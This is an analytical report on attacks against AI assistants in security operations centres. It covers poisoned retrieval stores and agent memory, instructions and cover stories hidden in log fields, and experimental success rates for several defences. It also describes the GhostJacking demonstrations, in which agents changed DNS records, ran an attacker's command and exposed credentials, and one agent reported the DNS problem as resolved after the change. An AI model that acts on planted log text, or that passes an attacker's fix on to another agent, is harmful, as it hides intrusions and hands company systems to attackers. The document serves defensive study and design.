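Security tools have already taken in bad data from public sources. Ranade and colleagues describe a case, reported by McAfee researchers, in which someone uploaded altered copies of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Detection systems that used the site's data then classified the altered files as the same ransomware. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris note a gap in research on detecting fabricated intelligence and propose using language models to fill it.

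### Who can write to a SOC's stores

The PoisonedRAG attacker needed to be able to add text and make a good guess at the question. Guessing the question may be easier than it sounds in a SOC, because a copilot often builds its search from the alert, which describes what the intruder did. The intruder's choice of file name or tool therefore influences the search terms.

The ability to add text depends on the store.

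| Store | Who can write to it | What a false entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat feeds | Anyone whose reports, posts or samples the feed collects | Make a hostile address look harmless, or blame the wrong group |
| Response procedures | Staff who edit them, or an intruder using a staff account | Remove a step, such as isolating the computer |
| Lists of approved activity | Administrators, often at the request of the team that wants an exception | Make an intruder's tool look permitted |
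| Closed cases | Analysts, and any assistant that drafts notes or closes alerts | Supply a precedent for closing a real attack |
| Agent memory | The agent itself and, indirectly, anyone whose text it reads | Carry a false claim into later investigations |

Threat feeds are the easiest source for an outsider to reach, but other organisations read them too and may report an error. An outsider would usually need a stolen account to change a procedure or an approved list. Closed cases and agent memory are harder to protect because writing to them is part of everyday work. An intruder can cause a false entry there without any special access if someone investigates the intruder's actions and records the wrong conclusion.

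A planted document can also do harm by crowding out legitimate evidence, even if it contains no convincing lie. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures how documents that resemble the question push such evidence out of the retrieved passages. In a SOC, a vague page about macros could displace the procedure in which analysts check an unfamiliar address.

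### How one mistaken closure becomes a precedent

Suppose the 02:14 alert was a real intrusion and the script runs every night. On the first night, the analyst mistakes the script for the accounts macro and closes the case with a short note. The system adds the note to its retrieval store.

On the second night, the assistant finds that note along with four older cases about the genuine macro. It reports that the script and the address both match a case an analyst judged harmless. The address was suspicious on the first night because it was new to the firm, but the assistant now presents its earlier appearance as a reason for closing the alert. The analyst agrees and adds a second note.

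By the sixth night, the five most similar cases are the five earlier alerts from the same intrusion. They fill every place in the prompt, as the planted texts did in PoisonedRAG, although nobody planted these. The assistant can truthfully say that analysts closed five matching alerts, but all five closures depend on one unchecked guess.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help the intruder. If analysts judged each night's alert afresh and recognised the attack 60% of the time, the chance of missing it five nights running would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they recognised it only 10% of the time after one mistaken closure, that chance would rise to 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 26%.

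Even an accurate case history can mislead. Because real attacks are so rare, an assistant checking an attack that resembles routine activity would probably retrieve five accurate records of harmless alerts. Extra correct passages protected Zhang and colleagues' stores because they contained the right answer to the question the attacker was targeting, but five accurate records of the accounts macro don't establish whether tonight's script is that macro.

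The assistant may not reliably catch false entries. In Liu and Gao's code audits, most models were less likely to examine false assurances than false alarms, and a past case wrongly marked "harmless" is a false assurance. No experiment described here measured how past cases affect alert triage, so it is unknown how serious the danger is in a working SOC.

The loop resembles the "suppression drift" that Ndichu and colleagues describe in filters trained on analysts' verdicts. A retrieved precedent takes effect sooner, on the next alert, because nobody has to retrain a model. It is also easier to undo, because staff can delete the records if they can find them all.

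### False claims in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions so that they don't have to start again each time. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes how a false claim could enter such notes at a help desk. While investigating why a user called Bob can't log in, an agent reads a support log in which an outsider claims that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent treats the claim as fact, gives Bob administrator rights and records that he has them. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests more because of its own note, which doesn't mention the outsider.

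Text planted in an agent's memory can also reach the prompt without going through the similarity search that PoisonedRAG had to get past. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces one planted instruction from an agent's first session to the material supplied before its twentieth. The memory system had stored the text in a section that it adds to every prompt. In another example, a search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the planted text. The system then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, one of which contained it. A filter that inspected only the search results would have missed it.

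A single success rate is hard to interpret. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures separately whether a system stores a false memory, whether the memory remains after a dormant period and whether it reaches an agent's prompt. A defence may do well on the last measure while the false entry stays in the store, where a later question could still get it past the filter.

### Provenance, write controls, expiry and cross-checking

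A provenance record shows who wrote an entry, when, and on what evidence. For closed cases, it should also list any earlier cases the analyst or assistant relied on. The accounts alerts would then lead back to the first night's note, so the assistant could count them as one precedent instead of five. Staff could also find and delete the whole chain once they discovered the mistake.

In *Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, Huang, Atta and Mehmood (2026) propose strengthening these records by verifying the source of each item cryptographically and linking stored entries with hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. They give no figures for how well this works. It should expose tampering, but the analyst's mistaken note would pass every check, because she had permission to write it and nobody altered it afterwards.

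The source of an agent's memory is also hard to trace after the fact. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that searches an agent's activity logs for actions based on memory. Every harmless message that drew on memory triggered it too. Investigators can use such a detector to decide where to look, but not to identify which memory is false.

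Write controls limit who can add or change entries. They suit response procedures and approved lists, which change rarely enough for a second person to approve each edit. They are much harder to apply to closed cases. A SOC that closes 3,000 alerts a day could limit precedents to 30 of them, each investigated again by a reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict. At 10 minutes each, this would take five hours a day. It would take less work to keep an assistant's own conclusions out of the store until a person has confirmed them against the logs.

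Another option is to score writers by their past reliability, but a patient attacker can earn a good score. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) uses trust scores to protect a memory shared by several agents. It identifies an agent that behaves normally for a long time before adding false entries as the hardest attacker to detect.

Expiry dates remove old entries automatically. For example, an exception for a contractor's remote-access tool should end when the contract does. But a 90-day limit on closed cases would not have stopped the accounts intrusion, because each night's closure created a new record. The limit has to run from the last time someone examined the evidence, and a later case that only cites an earlier one should keep the earlier date. Short limits also delete correct entries, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a store with few correct passages on a subject is easier to poison.

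Cross-checking compares an entry with something outside the store. In the accounts case, the server's schedule would show whether the macro ran at 02:14. This check works whether the false note came from an attacker or a tired analyst, and a program can often do it without adding to anyone's workload. A SOC could let past cases raise suspicion without further evidence, but require current evidence of this kind before closing an alert.

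The same method can repair a store. In a test from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent compares its memory with authoritative documents, corrects or deletes only the entries it can confirm are unsafe, and searches again to check that the repair worked. The result depends on the documents being correct and the attacker being unable to change them. Agreement between two threat feeds is weaker evidence, because both may have copied the same report.

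Cross-checking also has to cover the facts that link one record to another. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages that produce the attacker's answer only when combined with genuine ones. In a SOC, a genuine rule might allow backup servers to copy large amounts of data at night, and a planted note might describe an intruder's computer as a new backup server. An assistant that checked only the rule would find it authentic and close the alert. To catch the planted note, it would also need to look up the computer in the firm's equipment register.

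## Instructions hidden in logs: an experiment with 48 conditions

An outsider usually needs a stolen account or an analyst's mistake to plant a false record in a retrieval store, but needs neither to get text into a log. A web server records the page each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and a login service records each username tried. The visitor chooses all of this text, so an intruder who probes a website writes part of the evidence about the probe and can include a sentence meant for the language model that will read it.

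A SOC deliberately collects hostile traffic and gives it to the model to read, whereas other forms of indirect prompt injection depend on the victim's assistant opening a particular web page or document.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates this with a web server, a remote-login service and a failed Windows logon. LevelBlue put hidden instructions in log fields that an outsider controls and asked three different models to summarise the logs. Each summary gave a false source address for the traffic. The Windows summary also blamed a payroll computer, which could send an analyst to investigate the wrong machine. Documentation had suggested that Windows usernames were limited to 20 characters, but the log kept all 120 that the tester typed. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix. These are single examples, so they show that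 the attack can work but not how often.

### The design of the experiment

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often instructions hidden in logs work on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their simulated attacker had no password and no access to the internal network. The attacker knew that a language model would read the logs, but not what instructions the SOC had given it. The model could not run commands or change records, so the attacker could influence only its output to the analyst.

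For each condition, a program generated 200 log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to read a website's database, and 80 were harmless. The researchers added hostile text to one field of every malicious entry. They used four kinds of text:

- Direct orders told the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- False authority posed as a note from a SOC administrator or team leader who had already approved the entry.
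- Imitated structure copied the markers that might end a log and introduce a verdict, so that the attacker's words looked like an analyst's conclusion.
- Fake encoding made an order look like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. It did each task with no defence and with each of three simple defences. Tagging meant putting markers around every field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted data. Filtering combined tagging with a program that blanked out suspicious phrases. Fixed forms combined tagging with a restricted set of answers, such as three labels or three prewritten recommendations. Four kinds of text, four defence settings and three tasks make 48 conditions.

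An attack counted as successful if the model labelled the entry harmless or advised against acting on it. It also counted if, in its summary, the model followed the hostile text's instructions, left out the attack or ended with an unjustified all-clear.

### False authority and imitated structure

The table shows the success rates for the two kinds of text that worked.

| Task | Hostile text | No defence | Tagging | Tagging and filtering | Tagging and fixed forms |
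|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never changed a label. They corrupted at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Fake encoding never worked at all.

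Those failures are a useful comparison because Pandey and Bhujang did not report a test on the same attacks without hostile text. The model labelled none of the 120 attacks harmless when they carried a direct order, so it was not simply missing them. With false authority and no defence, it labelled 82 of 120 harmless. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight once someone in charge had apparently approved the entry.

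The zeros may overstate the model's resistance. The published success rates cover only the malicious entries, and a model that calls nearly everything an attack would also resist direct orders. GPT-4o mini tends in that direction. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), it wrongly flagged 16 of 30 harmless alerts in one set that contained no hostile text, while GPT-5 flagged none. The University of Illinois paper *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) notes that most evaluations pair the attacker's success rate with a check that the answers remain useful. Without that check, a defence that makes the model flag everything would score as well as one that helps it tell attacks from harmless entries.

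In the earlier calculation with 1,000 attacks, the analyst who accepted 90% of the model's wrong verdicts no longer benefited from the model once its miss rate reached about 17%. An attacker who used the better text for labelling would raise the miss rate to 68% with no defence, 17% with tagging, 22% with filtering and 33% with fixed forms. This comparison assumes that every attack carries hostile text, which is far from true today.

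### Why a fixed form can make labels worse

Tagging cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%, but adding a fixed form raised it to 33%. With 120 attacks in each condition, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrower choice of answers makes a model that has already partly accepted the false claim more likely to answer "harmless". But they also describe the form as being applied after the model has answered, in which case it could not have influenced the answer. The rise would then more likely come from converting vague replies, such as "looks approved but unusual", into definite labels. A SOC that uses fixed labels can avoid part of this problem by sending every unclear reply to a person.

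Filters can also make attacks more successful. Filtering raised the success rate of direct orders in summaries from 5% to 15%, perhaps because blanking out phrases removed some of the evidence too.

The researchers built a simple simulator of an analyst model from earlier published findings. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labels, but the actual figure was zero. Developers have probably trained models against the best-known phrases, so a SOC that tests its assistant only with orders to ignore instructions will learn very little. The gap between simulator and model is also a reason not to assume that the results for GPT-4o mini hold for its successors.

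### Summaries that leave out the attack

Imitated structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, yet Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "harmless" label in any of them. Labelling involves one decision, and a wrong label is easy to count. Writing a summary also involves choosing which facts matter, which to omit and how firmly to state them, and an attacker can succeed by influencing any of these choices. If the summary of a break-in attempt mentions a web request at 02:14 and a normal reply from the server, every word may be true, but the analyst has no reason to open the log.

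A program that checks summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. It would need to check whether the summary includes the suspicious part of the logged request.

The reported zero is probably slightly too low, because the one corrupted summary that the paper prints describes the entry as having "been classified as benign", which looks like an explicit label. The broader measure also depends on judging when a summary has played down an attack. Even so, the fall from 96% to 27% with filtering is much too large to be explained by how the measures are defined.

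Fixed forms kept the model from describing the attack misleadingly in free text, but 38% of the summaries were still corrupted because the model could choose the wrong template.

### What the average leaves out

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed forms. Each average covers 12 combinations of text and task. Half of these involve direct orders or fake encoding, which rarely worked, so they lower the average with or without a defence.

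An attacker has no reason to use text that fails. The table recalculates the averages from the published rates.

| Hostile text included | No defence | Tagging | Tagging and filtering | Tagging and fixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| False authority and imitated structure | 50.5% | 33.2% | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| The best kind for each task | 67.7% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 30.3% |

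Against an attacker who knows what works, the best defence leaves a success rate of about a quarter rather than an eighth. Fixed forms are also no longer the strongest defence, because filtering does slightly better against the texts such an attacker would use. Fixed forms led in the overall average because they stopped the last few direct orders. Nobody tested the two defences together, though a SOC would probably want both.

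The success rate for a whole intrusion can differ from the rate for one log entry. Suppose an intrusion leaves five entries and the model judges each separately. If hostile text fools the model 33% of the time and the results are independent, it succeeds on all five only 0.4% of the time. In practice the results would not be independent, since a sentence that fools the model once will often fool it again, and this raises the intruder's chances. But some of the five entries may come from systems whose logs the intruder cannot write to, which lowers them.

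### One entry at a time

The model in the experiment read a single log entry, so there was little other text that could weaken the effect of the hostile text. Most summaries in a SOC cover many entries.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* ran 2,250 trials on five small open-weight models that summarised web logs. A line planted in the logs told the models to refer the incident to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of all trials, and in 60.4% of those with ten log entries, one of them planted. With 50 entries, the planted line still reached the model every time but never worked. With 100, the search that chose entries for the model never selected it.

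Repeating the planted line did not help the attacker. In batches of ten, attacks with several copies of the line succeeded in only 13.6% of trials, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise.

So the 96% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, but analysts routinely create the conditions for it. An analyst who suspects one computer will narrow the search to its last few entries, and the intruder's own lines are the most likely to match.

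Attackers can also split hostile text across several log entries in a batch, so that a filter checking each entry separately would miss it. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. The model read the pieces together and followed them 76.4% of the time. Their test used 12,847 entries, 2,569 of them hostile, and three models in production use. The attacks had more goals than in Pandey and Bhujang's study, including raising false alarms and extracting information. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. A combination of input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced this to 8.4%.

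### Newer models and cover stories

GPT-4o mini was two years old when Pandey and Bhujang published their paper, and much stronger models were available. Models differ widely in how often they carry out planted commands. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The closest test of alert triage on a 2026 frontier model is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale simulated a large technology company's systems, with 35 kinds of log, and had Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite decide which alerts analysts should see. To measure the effect of hostile text, he compared each attack with an identical copy without the text. Fixed instructions barely worked, even in the harsher of two tests, where he put them in every field the attacker could write. In that test they led flash-lite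 to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none, and Gemini 4 sometimes treated the activity as more suspicious.

Canale then let the attacker adapt. A language model wrote a text for each attack, saw only the verdict and tried again.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the adaptive attacker could target | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any hostile text | 19 | 4 |
| Closed after the first attempt, of the rest | 22% | 17% |
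| Closed after further attempts, of the rest | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised the activity or a ticket number offered as a reason for it. They resemble what Pandey and Bhujang call false authority, except that they contain no instructions.

Gemini 4 is much less likely to follow commands hidden in logs than the models in the older tests, but a false cover story can still mislead it. Telling it to treat log fields as data does not help, because the cover story is data, and a real administrator's note might contain the same explanation. The main risk is now that the model will accept a false explanation as true, a mistake that a careful human analyst could also make.

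Only four of the 24 attacks on Gemini 4 succeeded (17%), but this is a small sample, and an attacker with more attempts or a stronger model might do better. Gemini 4 also made mistakes without being manipulated. In another test with no hostile text, it left no alerts for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found.

There is even less evidence from real logs. Pandey and Bhujang used program-generated entries, as did Canale. Real logs contain cut-off lines and fields that each vendor rewrites, which could destroy a hostile sentence or leave it intact. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, comes closest to a field test. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tested whether text in them steers the agents that read it. The abstract reports no success rates.

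### A second model as a filter

A filter that looks for known phrases will not recognise new wording. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tried a more flexible filter, in which a language model reads each log line first and blocks it if it contains instructions to the reader rather than just a description of an attack.

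The filter caught 189 of 200 hostile lines (94.5%). The same model caught only 50 without the filter software. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless lines from LogHub, a public collection of system logs. The median time per line rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, because a line that passes needs three calls to the model instead of one. Adding a small, fast model to decide which lines needed the full check almost eliminated the delay, but the share caught fell to 58%.

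The researchers took most of the 200 hostile lines from public collections of requests for harmful content and made them look like log entries. Such requests stand out in a log far more than a cover story like "Approved maintenance, ticket 4471", so the 94.5% figure is weak evidence about cover stories.

Blocking also lets intruders hide attacks, because a blocked line never reaches the model that analyses the logs. An intruder could add an obvious instruction so that the filter withholds the record of the attack. The system must therefore report what it blocked, as it must with log extracts that a model refuses to read. A blocked line is better treated as an alert in its own right, since harmless traffic rarely contains instructions to a SOC's language model.

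### Asking the model to cite its evidence

Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite specific fields before it calls anything harmless, but they did not test this. Canale's results suggest that citations alone are a weak safeguard. His models had to list the events behind each verdict, and they never cited one that did not exist. On real attacks, 68% of the events that Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack, but it still closed some of the alerts.

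Citations may also be patchy for reasons unrelated to an attacker. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated reconstructed intrusions and cited individual log records. When the agents had logs only from individual computers, the total share of the intruders' actions that they properly supported fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer adequately supported 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, although the necessary records were still available.

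A citation rule would be stronger if it accepted only fields that the attacker cannot write. A username or a browser's user-agent string could then raise suspicion but not justify closing an alert, as with a past case in a retrieval store. A program can enforce this rule because it can track where each field came from. The rule would be somewhat inconvenient, since genuine explanations from administrators often arrive in fields that attackers can also write.

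### Limiting which alerts the model may close

Tags, filters and citations are meant to improve the model's verdict. Canale also tested a rule that limits the verdict's effect. In his complete system, the detectors send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close any other alert only if it reports at least 90% confidence.

Across three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Whether analysts saw the other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which hid none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed two of the alerts that carried a cover story, but each attack had also set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

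The rule reduces the danger but does not remove it, since the model still hid four attacks in three new simulated periods. The rule also works only if the detectors notice an attack and rate it as serious. They had been tuned on 16 types of attack. On ten other types, the complete system found only 14 of 81 attacks, and most of the missed attacks never produced an alert.

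## Security agents that can act on what they read

In Canale's simulation, hostile text could at worst hide an alert. An agent with more privileges can do more damage, sometimes to systems the intruder could not have reached directly.

| What the agent may do | What it might do when misled |
|---|---|
| Close alerts | Hide a real attack |
| Query systems | Look up passwords or customer records and reveal them |
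| Block addresses | Cut off a customer or supplier |
| Isolate computers | Disconnect a healthy machine and leave the infected one online |
| Change settings | Redirect the company's web traffic or switch off a protection |

If an agent with permission to isolate computers had acted on LevelBlue's false Windows summary, it might have disconnected the payroll computer on payday. The attacker would then have caused an outage using the SOC's own tools. An agent's action takes effect at once, without the time an analyst would have to check the summary. Staff can reverse a disconnection in minutes, but they can't reverse the leak of a password outside the company.

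### GhostJacking

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue AI agents, demonstrated an attack of this kind at the DEF CON 34 conference on 9 August 2026. It called the technique GhostJacking. The main example involved Cloudflare, whose web application firewall blocks suspicious requests before they reach a customer's website. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the sequence:

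1. The attacker sent a request that the firewall would block. One field contained text that looked like a security scanner's output.
2. The firewall blocked the request and kept the text in its log.
3. A user asked an AI agent to review the logged errors and fix them.
4. The agent took the text for a genuine finding and "fixed" it by changing the company's DNS records, which tell other computers where to send its web traffic and email.

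The agent then reported the problem as resolved, although the attacker could now receive the company's traffic. The firewall had worked correctly. The agent had permission to read the log and to change DNS records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026) reports Tenet's explanation that other defences did not detect the change because the agent had broken no rules.

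According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet said the attack "worked 9 times out of 10" against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If that means nine of ten runs, the true success rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. SC Media identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In Shah's tests, the same model carried out none of the commands planted in logs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the model's task and the software around it may have differed. Tenet's text was also written to look like a finding, and the user had asked the agent to deal with findings. Canale's adaptive attacker likewise succeeded with cover stories after plain instructions had failed. Resisting one set of planted commands is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to trust with privileges.

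Tenet also had one AI session devise an attack on another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking session tried again until it succeeded. An agent that explains its refusals may help an attacker who can read them, though an outsider who writes to a company's logs would not normally see the agent's replies.

### Fake error reports and a second agent

Tenet's other two demonstrations used fake error reports sent to Datadog, which collects logs and performance data, and Sentry, which collects error reports from software. Both services give customers keys that websites often include in their public code so that visitors' browsers can report faults. Anyone who copies a key can send a false report.

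Tenet planted a fake urgent alert in Datadog. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran a command from the alert and exposed passwords and cloud credentials.

The Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's assistant, Seer, read a false report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then acted on Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's code. Antipov notes that the coding agent could do this without receiving the original instruction directly. A filter that looked for text from outsiders might have found nothing suspicious in the coding agent's input, because it came from a trusted product.

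The table compares these attacks with related work.

| Attack or study | What the attacker could do | Result | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostJacking, Cloudflare | Send a web request | Agent changed DNS records | 9 times out of 10 with Claude Code |
| GhostJacking, Datadog | Send a report with a public key | Agent ran a command and exposed credentials | No rate reported |
| GhostJacking, Sentry | Send a report with a public key | One agent persuaded another to run code | No rate reported |
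| Shah's *LogJack* | Plant commands in logs | Agents carried out the commands | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model |
| Seymour's DEF CON 34 poster | Write to fields that reach a production SIEM | Tested whether the text steers agents | No rate in the abstract |

Tenet's demonstrations involved coding agents, which can often run commands on an engineer's computer. A security agent that can only isolate machines or close alerts could not leak credentials in the same way.

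### Laboratory tests and estimates of exposure

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes the GhostJacking attacks as laboratory tests and reports no confirmed use against a real company. PointGuard AI sells controls for AI agents, so it has no obvious reason to understate the danger.

Tenet Security's earlier *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described a similar attack through Sentry, called Agentjacking. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This is good evidence that real agents will act on text sent by a stranger. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of companies whose agents read the report and ignored it.

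Estimates of how many companies GhostJacking could affect vary widely. Tenet found 48 organisations, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare arrangement. It extrapolated from 73 public documents about those organisations to an estimate of more than 15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim seems to be based on product use, since 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare's firewall is exposed to the DNS attack only if it also has an agent that can read blocked requests and change DNS records.

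### What the vendors did

Tenet told all three companies about its findings in June 2026. Sentry responded to the earlier attack by adding a content filter. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that this filter blocked one specific text and that Sentry declined to make a deeper change, calling it "technically not defensible". The account is second-hand, and the site's bylines suggest that its articles are machine-written, so the quotation needs confirmation from Sentry.

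The available account of Cloudflare's and Datadog's position comes from Tenet, which said the platforms acknowledge that they cannot fix the weakness at their end. That position would be reasonable, because a firewall that deleted hostile text from its log would also delete evidence that analysts need, and a human can read the same text safely. But a vendor could label fields that outsiders control and make its connections for AI agents read-only by default.

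Cloudflare already does something similar for its own staff. Its *Scaling MCP adoption* (April 2026) describes internal MCP connections that deny changes by default and log activity. If the agent in Tenet's demonstration had lacked permission to change DNS records, it could have been misled by the planted text without affecting the company's traffic.

### Why cyber agencies expect injection to remain possible

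The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts its next words from everything in the prompt.

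The NCSC therefore advised developers to limit what a misled model can do. It added that language models may be unsuitable for systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable. In 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had already described indirect prompt injection as an intrinsic weakness of the technology.

A low success rate can still be dangerous when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose that better training and filters reduce the chance that an agent acts on a planted instruction to 1%. If the agent reads 100 such instructions and the results are independent, the chance that it acts on at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that resists one instruction will often resist similar ones, so the real figure may be lower. Even so, a company would be unwise to let an agent with a 1% failure rate control who receives its email.

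### Separating the reader from the privileges

One design gives tools only to a model that never reads hostile text and leaves the reading to a second model without tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. A second model, without tools, extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

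Suppose an analyst asks a security agent to compare the addresses behind today's blocked requests with a list of known threats. The program fetches the log, extracts the addresses and looks them up. Text in the log might corrupt an address, but it cannot add a step that changes DNS records.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking jobs, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text in a typical task. Many companies can tolerate those drawbacks, but investigations are less predictable than office tasks. An analyst often decides what to search for next after reading something unexpected, and a program written in advance can't always allow for that.

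This design also protects less well against alert suppression than against a DNS takeover. If the program includes a step that closes the alert when the second model answers "harmless", an attacker only needs to change that answer, and the program will close the alert while still following the analyst's instructions. A SOC would still need a rule against closing alerts based on text that an outsider wrote.

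The Sentry demonstration showed that using two agents is not enough protection. Seer read the hostile report and only the coding agent held the privileges, but Seer could pass free text to the coding agent. A stricter boundary would let Seer pass only the type of error and the line of code where it occurred. The coding agent would then lose some useful advice, and an engineer would have to work out more of the fix.

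Cloudflare (2026) takes a less restrictive approach in its Managed Defense service, which it described on 7 October. Fixed programs collect the evidence, AI models interpret it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. Hostile text should therefore have little influence over which evidence the system collects, but it could still distort the models' interpretation. Analysts would then have to catch the error, which is difficult when the advice is fluent.

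### Limiting tools and connections

Tenet offers a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Claude Code and Cursor (another coding agent). It blocks outgoing network connections by default, asks a person to approve each command, restricts access to stored credentials and tells the agent to distrust what its tools return. SC Media gives no success rates with the tool installed, but the way each restriction works suggests which attacks it could stop.

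| Restriction | Cloudflare attack | Datadog and Sentry attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing connections by default | Little help if the agent may still contact Cloudflare | Stops the agent downloading the attacker's code or sending secrets out |
| Make the logging connection read-only | Stops the DNS change if no other connection allows it | Little help if the agent can run commands on the engineer's computer |
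| Remove the ability to run commands | Little help, because the change goes through an approved tool | Stops the attack |

A SOC has to consider an agent's tools together, since a read-only log connection does not protect against an agent that can change DNS records with another tool. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends keeping agents that read alerts away from identity systems, DNS and production computers. This is expert advice rather than a tested result. The main drawback is slower urgent responses, because a person or a separate program must carry them out.

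The restrictions can also have flaws. Tenet found that Claude Desktop's sandbox, which limits the outside servers that Anthropic's assistant can contact, accepted a permission token supplied in a malicious document. The token came from the attacker's environment and allowed data to leave the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw before the talk.

An assistant that cannot change anything may also leak information through its answers. CyberScoop describes research by the security company Noma on Grafana, a monitoring product with an AI assistant. An outsider could put instructions in Grafana's logs without a password. Grafana checked web addresses, but Noma found a format that passed the check but made the user's browser contact the attacker's server. A "read-only" restriction therefore needs to cover both what the agent does and what the user's browser does with its answer.

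### Approving closures as well as disruptive actions

Tenet recommends that a person approve every command before an agent runs it, while IANS would require approval for high-impact changes to infrastructure. Neither rule would necessarily cover an agent closing an alert. This disrupts nothing, but one wrongly closed alert may help an intruder more than a wrongly blocked address that customers complain about within minutes.

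Requiring approval for everything would take a lot of analysts' time. Suppose an agent handles 3,000 alerts a day, proposing to close 2,900 of them and to take 10 disruptive actions. Reviewing each disruptive action for five minutes would take 50 minutes a day, but reviewing each closure for even one minute would take more than 48 hours, the full working day of six analysts. Those analysts would probably soon stop reading what they approved.

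If 5% of the closures involve the company's most important systems, approving only those would take about two and a half hours. The SOC could audit a random sample of the rest. Canale's rule of sending the most serious alerts straight to analysts works similarly.

Approvers also need to see more than the agent's explanation. In the Cloudflare case, a request to "resolve the DNS finding" would have looked like routine maintenance. The approval screen should show the old and new DNS records, who owns the new destination, and which log field prompted the change. An analyst could then see that the only reason to redirect the company's email was a line written by someone whose request the firewall had blocked. Ordinary software should fill in that screen, since a misled agent might describe its action inaccurately.

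### Records the agent cannot alter

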